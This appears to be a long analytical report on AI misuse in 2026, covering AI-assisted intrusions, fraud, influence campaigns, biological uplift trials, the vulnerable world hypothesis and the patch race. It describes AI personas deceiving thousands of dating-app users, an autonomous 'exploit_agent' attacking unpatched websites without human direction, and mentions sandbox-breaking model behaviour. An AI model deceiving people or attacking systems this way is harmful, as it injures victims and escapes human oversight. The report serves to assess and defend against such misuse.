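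AISI does not sell models or security software, and it can repeat its tests under the same conditions, which nobody can do with a real intrusion. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply best to small, poorly defended networks where the attacker is already inside. AISI also tested a stronger model than the ones used in the criminal cases.

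### Skill and labour

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." This bold claim covers both the labour and the skill an attack needs, and the evidence on labour is strong. Single operators and small teams now work through dozens of targets at once, which used to take a large staff. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* describes a case from the security company Acronis in which one person directed more than ten AI models through messaging apps. The infrastructure supported activity involving emergency services in Taiwan, universities in Thailand and telephone data in Mexico.

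The cases give mixed evidence about skill. The Indonesian attacker is the clearest support for Anthropic's claim, because he got into government systems even though CrowdStrike judged his knowledge of security to be limited. The most striking case in Anthropic's own report is a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) who worked alone in the spring of 2026, targeting 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and getting inside at least 14 of them. The stolen data included about 140,000 records with users' political opinions. With Claude's help, the hacktivist then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. But the hacktivist was able to plan a month-long campaign and design specialised tools for it, and Anthropic does not establish what they could have done without AI.

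Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking team that targeted roughly fifty organisations and had agents searching for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One line of this work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but they are weak support for the claim because they were studying computing and one had done an internship at a security company. They were beginners with some training, and they achieved what would normally take a larger and more experienced team.

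In other cases, AI helped attackers who were already skilled work faster. Public reporting connects GTG-20006 with Midnight Blizzard, the group Western governments blame for the 2020 SolarWinds breach, which reached several American government departments before anyone had AI agents of this kind. Vapor Panda has been breaking into organisations since 2021, and ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale well before its suspected affiliates used Claude. Anthropic nonetheless lists a state espionage operator among its examples of attackers who no longer need to be sophisticated.

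Many of the attacks may also have been unsophisticated. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, although the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The Indonesian attacker succeeded by exploiting ordinary weaknesses. No case here shows a novice getting into a well-defended network. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people with little skill can now carry out basic attacks, and that people with some skill can carry them out on a scale that used to need a team. According to Mynavi News, CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that agents are turning basic intrusion into a commodity. It thinks that low-skilled attackers could match the scale of organised criminals or state-linked groups within 12 months.

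Basic attacks can still do great damage, especially when they are fast. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that when working attack code for a flaw was public, 88 percent of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release, which leaves little time to install a patch. But more automation does not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step.

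Dynamite did not make expertise worthless either. Narodnaya Volya relied on Nikolai Kibalchich, a former engineering student, to design the bombs that killed the tsar in 1881. AI-assisted hacking fits Cronin's thesis because it gives small groups reach that only large organisations used to have. Avant's objection also holds, because state hackers and criminals are using the same models and in some cases the same free software. So far, the intruders have used this reach to steal, expose and extort. Nobody has shown that these intrusions killed anyone, which is a large difference from dynamite and the Kalashnikov.

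### Fraud and influence operations

Fraud depends on conversation, which language models do well. The dating-app operation in Anthropic's report ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Users paid for more messages with in-app coins and could not tell that about three in four of the profiles were AI. The personas stayed in character even with people who disclosed serious illness or acute distress. These figures measure the scale of the deception but not how much money the victims lost. In a better-known case, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with faked versions of colleagues. Hong Kong police reported the crime and the firm later confirmed that it was the victim, so the evidence does not depend on an AI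 company's account. But the loss came from one well-prepared trick, so it does not show how much AI adds to fraud as a whole.

Influence operations have better measures of reach, and most of the ratings are low. Anthropic rates its nine cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in a single community on one platform, up to six. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but reached only category two because few real readers responded. Spindel's remark that new media may only mean more people speaking into a void fits these sites well. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake accounts, was also rated two. The highest rating among the cases that Anthropic describes in most detail is a four, for a Russian operation in the Central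 African Republic whose content aired daily on an FM station that investigators say the Wagner mercenary group had founded. The operation's reach came from the station, which had listeners before Claude wrote anything for it. Low ratings partly reflect Anthropic's own intervention, since it shut down some operations before they could build an audience. The scale also measures who might have encountered the content, not whether they believed it.

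## How much AI adds to what an attacker could already do

Uplift is the ability to do harm that AI adds. Measuring it requires a baseline, an estimate of what the same person could have done with search engines, textbooks and colleagues. A chatbot that explains how a well-known poison affects the body gives no uplift to someone who could have read the same thing in a library.

Estimates of how much AI helps an attacker depend heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares AI with the internet, because that is the alternative people can reach most easily. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities compares it with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so that a new model doesn't look harmless just because last year's model gave the same help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) estimates both how much risk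 Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models and what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. These estimates can differ widely. For example, each of five companies could add almost nothing to the risk from the other four, even if the five together have made an attack much easier.

Biological and chemical weapons are the usual test of uplift. They could kill far more people than the break-ins and frauds that criminals now carry out with AI. Few groups have managed to make them, so even modest help could matter. Anthropic adds that cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have lowered some material obstacles, which makes a lack of know-how a more important one.

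### The arithmetic of uplift

AI can increase the expected harm from attacks by raising the number of people who try, the share of them who succeed, or the damage each success does. Expected harm is the product of these three factors, so increases in more than one of them multiply together.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or about one a decade. If AI triples both the number of groups and their chance of success, the expected number becomes 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 a year. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in a given year rises from about 10 percent to about 60 percent. If AI also doubled the average damage per successful attack, the expected harm would be 18 times the original.

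Making a weapon takes several steps, and failure at any of them ends the attempt, so a group's chance of success is itself a product of its chances at each step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five steps and a group has a 40 percent chance of getting past each one. Its overall chance is about 1 percent. If AI raises the chance at every step to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to about 3 percent. If AI instead makes success certain at one step and doesn't help with the other four, the overall chance rises only to about 2.6 percent. A little help with every step can therefore raise the overall chance more than perfect help with one. But if almost nobody gets past a particular step and AI cannot help with it, the overall chance stays low however much AI helps with the others.

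Professional forecasters seem to reason in a similar way. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. Given that result, they judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

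Nearly all the research concerns whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, and much less is known about whether it leads more people to try. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Google described a user who asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents. The request shows that the user was interested, but not that AI gave them the idea. AI might also make people overrate their chances, which would increase the number of attempts and lower the share that succeed.

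### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that even a well-equipped group can have a low chance of success. By the mid-1990s it had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories, and members with postgraduate training in biology and chemistry. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax. None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines, which is essentially harmless to people.

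The cult did better with chemistry, though it killed far fewer people than it had planned to. It built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory never worked properly. In June 1994 its members killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995, expecting a police raid, they released a hastily made, impure batch on five Tokyo subway trains during rush hour. Thousands of people went to hospital, and thirteen or fourteen died, depending on whether the count includes a victim who died many years later.

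Some of Aum's failures came from a lack of knowledge, and a modern chatbot might have helped with those, for example by warning members that their anthrax was harmless. It would have helped less with accidents, leaks, the need for secrecy and a leader whom followers were afraid to contradict. Aum's scientists were also not beginners, so the case is better evidence of what AI might do for a trained team than for a lone amateur.

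### Tacit knowledge

Many accounts of Aum's failure point to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. A student can read in a textbook that cells must be kept sterile, but learns what healthy cells look like by growing some and losing a few batches.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, uses an existing classification of tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skills. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. A language model can most plausibly supply the weak kind, because people can put it into words.

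In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made perhaps the fullest case that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public. She found that even governments with plenty of money and scientists struggled to develop bioweapons when teams could not pass on their skills, when managers interfered, or when secrecy kept specialists apart. A terrorist group has to work in secret too, usually with fewer people and less time.

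Jia and colleagues reply that this lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year.

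The dispute is therefore about how much judgement the simplest route requires. Jia and colleagues sensibly do not describe that route, so readers cannot check their claim about it. The people in their examples also learned with teachers, working laboratories and no need to hide. But they are right that anyone patient enough to practise can overcome inexperience.

Even if the skills are easy to learn, AI may not add much. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people, some of whom had Claude and some only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, because everyone did surprisingly well. The protocols were basic and the group was tiny, but the result illustrates why the baseline matters. If people can manage without AI, the danger is greater than it seemed and AI is responsible for less of it.

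### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

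The participants used a harmless stand-in for a virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building one from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no written procedures or help from staff, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

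Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). This difference is too small to be meaningful, since one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. Even that gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further before they failed, and a higher share of them completed the stage in 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

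Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). That range includes 1, which would mean AI has no effect, and values below 1, which would mean it reduces the chance of success. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

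The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial did not find a large effect, but its result of "no significant difference" does not show that there was no effect.

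The study also did not test a whole attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, get DNA orders past suppliers' screening, set up a laboratory, avoid the police or join the tasks into one continuous project. These simplifications probably made success more likely in both groups. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. A determined attacker might practise more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

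### Better answers from later models

The trial's low uplift surprised many people because models had been doing so well in written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026). More recently, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered the models' performance.

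A large multiplier can still leave novices with little skill. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* by thinkingaides points out that accuracy in that study rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Anthropic also found gains in written work in 2025, when it gave people up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans of those who had Claude 4 models without safeguards, and found fewer critical errors in them. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, so the newer models were apparently more useful for planning.

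There are two main explanations for the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory. Either hands-on skill was the obstacle, in which case better models will help only a little, or the models of 2025 gave bad advice, in which case better ones could help a lot. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations using the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely at a computer.

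The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 went into their final attempt with both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent. The models had often given incorrect advice, and according to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes.

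This weakens the argument that tacit knowledge explains the trial's result but does not refute it, because 17 of the 29 still failed, and people who chose the right materials may also have been more skilled with their hands. A correct answer from a newer model also does not show that a novice could complete the experiment. For the same reason, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater in digital analysis than in physical laboratory work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much more these models help with laboratory work.

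### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to protect their models before such trials finish. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers existing weapons, and the main worry is that a model could help individuals or small groups with limited resources make them. CB-2 covers new weapons, which a better-resourced team with expert members might use to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. In the arithmetic above, CB-1 is mostly about who can succeed, and CB-2 adds the damage each success could do.

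Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and says that its weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. In November, the company also judged its strongest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to lack CB-2 capabilities. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the tests behind that decision, in which teams of specialists used the model to produce research plans. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. But the model does not yet replace expert judgement. No plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

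OpenAI has a comparable level called "High", for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. It first applied the label in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, and kept later models in the GPT-5 series at that level. It called the first decision a precaution, because it had no definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic said much the same when it introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In both cases, the company could no longer rule out the danger but had not shown that it existed.

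A model can also cross a threshold without posing a high risk, because the company can add safeguards. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. Such ratings are reliable only if the safeguards work as assumed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic later found its biological classifiers had been off for contractors' traffic for 11 months. The company downgraded its February verdict as a result.

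Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 in August, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it might help. Anthropic writes the definition, runs the tests and sells the model, so it has an obvious interest in the result. However, the stricter safeguards on its top models also cost it business. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that the widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model.

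### Researchers with unclear aims

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve working scientists, so the trial of novices is weak evidence about them. These scientists already had laboratories, colleagues and training, so AI could at most make them faster or better at their work.

In one case, a researcher used Anthropic's models over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan experiments on how a dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help health authorities recognise a threatening strain in nature, but also help someone create one. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its stronger models for this, so the whole exchange took place on two of its weakest. The company judged the help to be mainly clerical.

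In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. One researcher told Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports for a national programme. The researcher could have been hiding a weapons project or protecting unpublished work. The classifiers let most of this through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep known weapons of mass harm away from novices, not to judge new research by experts.

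Anthropic argues that open malice usually marks an unsophisticated user, since a capable one would make the work look like ordinary science. Capital FM quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, telling the New York Times that nobody announces a plan to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way". The argument is reasonable, but it makes suspicion hard to disprove, because honest research looks like ordinary science too. The case for caution also rests partly on the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, cited by Anthropic, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

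Anthropic claims that scientists linked to governments of concern want American models enough to evade its controls, and that some of their work could contribute to a weapon. It does not claim that Claude has brought a biological attack closer. In the chikungunya project, the controls may have made little difference. Anthropic blocked the grant application and banned the accounts, but the research went ahead, and Claude later helped edit its results.

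### The sceptics' case and the reply

Sceptics have a good deal of evidence. The only large laboratory trial found no significant uplift, Aum failed despite having far more resources than most terrorists, and no known biological attack has depended on AI. People who want to kill also have simpler means, such as guns and explosives. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, called the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited" in remarks to the *New York Times*, which enikos.gr reported in Greek. He expects a larger effect from models that companies train directly on DNA and other biological data. Some of these can already design working viruses that do not exist in nature.

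People who worry about uplift answer that the absence of attacks is weak evidence when attacks are so rare. In the invented example, about 40 percent of years would pass without a successful attack even after AI had increased the expected number ninefold. They add that the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and that a contagious virus could do so much damage that even a small increase in its probability matters. Anthropic accepts that the risk has a low probability and a high impact, and says its own staff disagree about its size.

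The reply is convincing about the future but does not show that uplift is large today. It also lets anyone dismiss a trial that finds little uplift by saying that the next model will be better. The evidence best supports a modest estimate of uplift for novices using 2025 models, a higher but unmeasured one for 2026 models, and real time savings for experts.

Repeating the trial with current models would help most, but it would need many more people than the 2025 trial, which had about 77 in each group. If about 6.6 percent of novices with only the internet again completed the core sequence, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

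## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

Estimates of uplift describe what attackers could do with AI, but the harm also depends on what their targets do. A model that helps ten times as many people break into networks would do much less harm if it also helped software companies fix the flaws in their products first. The best-known argument that defence could fail is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some inventions would defeat any protection that present institutions can offer.

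### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His main example, "easy nukes", imagines that an atomic bomb could have been made with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined case, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some students would have worked out the reason. It could have banned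 glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. Sooner or later hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

The argument runs as follows:

1. If technological development continues, someone may invent a cheap and easy means of mass destruction.
2. Among the many people who could then use it, some would.
3. Present institutions could not stop all of them.
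4. Civilization would therefore be devastated unless those institutions changed.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. He also considers weapons that give governments an incentive to strike first, and harm that builds up from many small acts, as with climate change. The version about individuals and small groups is the most relevant to AI, because AI might give many more people the skills needed for an attack.

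The expected number of attackers is the number of people with access multiplied by the share of them who would attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would. If a million people have access, the expected number is 0.1, so there is probably no attacker, but if a billion do, it is 100. Even if the police stopped 99 percent of them, one would still get through on average, and the chance of at least one success would be about 63 percent.

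Whether a society can tolerate some successful attacks depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines a world in which five people with some skill could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a deadly enough virus, a single release would kill billions.

### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making small groups more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups do more damage over time with guns, poison, germs or hacking. Cronin's figures on dynamite and the Kalashnikov partly fill this gap, but they count bombings and rebel victories, not deaths per attacker. Hanson also warns that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy.

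His objection is a good answer to anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom's claim, since a long run of grey balls shows only that black ones are not common. But because there is no trend, the case for drastic measures rests on a thought experiment.

Another objection is that very few people who are capable of mass killing want to do it. Learning to make a weapon takes years, and people who spend years in laboratories tend to build careers, start families and have colleagues who would notice odd behaviour. Exceptions include Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited trained scientists, and the American army biodefence researcher who, the FBI concluded, posted the 2001 anthrax letters. Those letters killed five people, which is far short of mass destruction.

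Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or over 1,000 attackers among a billion people with access. He gives no measurement to support this. He argues more convincingly that the exact number may matter less than it seems, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one user or a thousand to devastate civilization. Halving the number of willing people would help only if the number needed lay between the old total and the new one, so he estimates that it would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent.

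AI could also weaken the link between skill and a settled life. If a model supplied the expertise, an attacker would not need to spend years among colleagues to acquire it. The extent of this change depends on uplift, meaning how much models add to what people can already do, and the evidence of uplift in laboratory work is modest so far.

Bostrom's proposed remedy attracts the most criticism. He says that to stop every attacker, states would need to watch everyone closely enough to interrupt an attack during its preparation. In the scheme he describes, each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officials send police when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He also wants a global authority strong enough to make every country take part.

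Such a system would be very useful to a dictator, and governments have a bad record with far weaker tools. Bostrom accepts the danger but replies that a state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, or require several independent bodies to approve each use. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic, and that waiting for proof is risky because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

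These replies are reasonable, but people would still be accepting a familiar danger in exchange for protection against a hypothetical one. Independent bodies can lose their independence, and a future government could turn the system fully on. Bostrom does not claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

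The remaining objection is that defences improve too. Bostrom agrees that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes good and cheap enough. The disagreement is about whether protection would arrive in time, which depends on the technology.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for equal effort. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is three to one. They wrote partly to answer critics who said the concept had no agreed definition and could not be measured.

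A single ratio can be misleading because the balance may change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go round it, so doubling its length to close the gap makes it far more than twice as useful. They find the same pattern in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, where growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

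In their software model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so when neither side has found more than N flaws, the expected number of usable flaws is:

A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender work equally hard to find flaws in a program that has ten, the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect first rises and then falls. It is 0.9 when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten.

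In this model, an AI tool that finds flaws faster has the same effect as extra effort by both sides. It could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, once they can find most of the flaws. Defenders also benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has also found.

The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Both simplifications matter a great deal in practice. After finding a flaw, real defenders still have to write a fix and install it on every affected machine.

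### When publication helps defenders

People usually can't protect themselves from a flaw until defenders disclose it, but disclosure also informs attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when disclosure is worth that risk. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI's critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

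Publishing information helps attackers most when they could not have found it themselves but can use it. A top intelligence service may know it already, and a complete beginner may not understand it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". How much publication helps defenders depends on whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

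Software does well on both counts. Programmers can often write a patch for a flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

Other fields have no remedy as easy as a software update. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only full remedy was to give up master keys, and each lock had to be changed by hand. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a nuclear bomb but does not help it defend against one. Knowing how to make a virus can help researchers develop a treatment, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine.

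Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI research often resembles these harder cases, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019 criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone to steal money. The flaw they exploited was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, but they consider only security and leave out the other benefits of open science.

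### The patch race in 2026

Software ought to be the easiest case for defenders, and AI has made them better at finding flaws. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws and another tool, CodeMender, to repair them. Google also says it may have prevented a large-scale attack by discovering one attacker's method early, though outsiders can't easily check whether the attack would have happened. At a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and repaired 43.

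According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI, because public records have no standard label for flaws found with AI. The flaws that AI probably found were more serious than the rest. Half of them allowed an attacker to run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers pointed their tools at sensitive parts of important software.

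These figures do not show whether defenders have reached the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where more searching for flaws favours them. That depends on how many flaws remain. Nobody knows the number, and programmers keep adding new ones. More than 1,500 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were in AI-related software, including the programs companies use to run agents.

Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is still only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) gives monthly averages from the same research. Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18 a month, while exploited zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about, rose only from 8 to 11. The rest are n-days, flaws the maker has already disclosed or fixed but that remain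 open on machines without the update. By subtraction, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 to about 7 a month.

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare a program's old and new versions, and the changed lines tend to point to the flaw. This used to be slow work for experts. AI is well suited to it because it only has to examine two versions of the code and some notes, whereas a search for a zero-day may cover a whole program.

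In mid-November 2026 Google reported that it had found a system called exploit_agent running on a server left open to the internet. The system used several language models and ran around the clock. It compared popular website software before and after security fixes, worked out what each fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it at sites that had not updated. Google said that it had never seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in through them "without a human in the loop". Records on the server suggested that whoever ran the system was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but Google has not said who that was.

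This goes further than the ARTEX cases, in which people still directed the work, although a person must have built exploit_agent and started it. The server also held stolen data, which suggests that some break-ins succeeded but does not prove that the AI carried them out alone.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, AI widens the Goldilocks zone. People who could not have worked out an attack from a patch can now have a program do it. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) describes an August attack on PaperCut, a printer-management program. Within four days of the flaws becoming public, attackers had apparently used a language model to develop and test their code, choose targets and attack on a large scale. In another case, a defensive AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did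 so within a week.

Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch. If attackers need 20 days to turn the patch into an attack, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts their time to 4 days, the exposure grows to 26 days. Even faster attacks could add at most 4 more days, so most of the remaining danger comes from the company's own delay. If it installed patches within 3 days, it would be protected before the attack was ready.

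Withholding patches would not solve the problem, since customers need them and zero-days would stay open. But the maker of an online service can repair its own servers before it tells anyone. Google notes that cloud companies often do this without listing the flaw publicly. Keeping up with attackers is much harder for a school or hospital that runs its own software and has few technical staff.

Mynavi News reports that many AI-written attacks do not work, and that some are easier to detect because they produce heavy traffic and recognisable code. In a Hindustan Times report, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". Google recommends AI agents as the defence and promotes its own Gemini models in the same report, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the advice to patch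 faster is sound.

On this evidence, AI has helped both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends mainly on how quickly a target can install a fix. Attackers have gained most against organisations that update slowly.

### Why biology is slower

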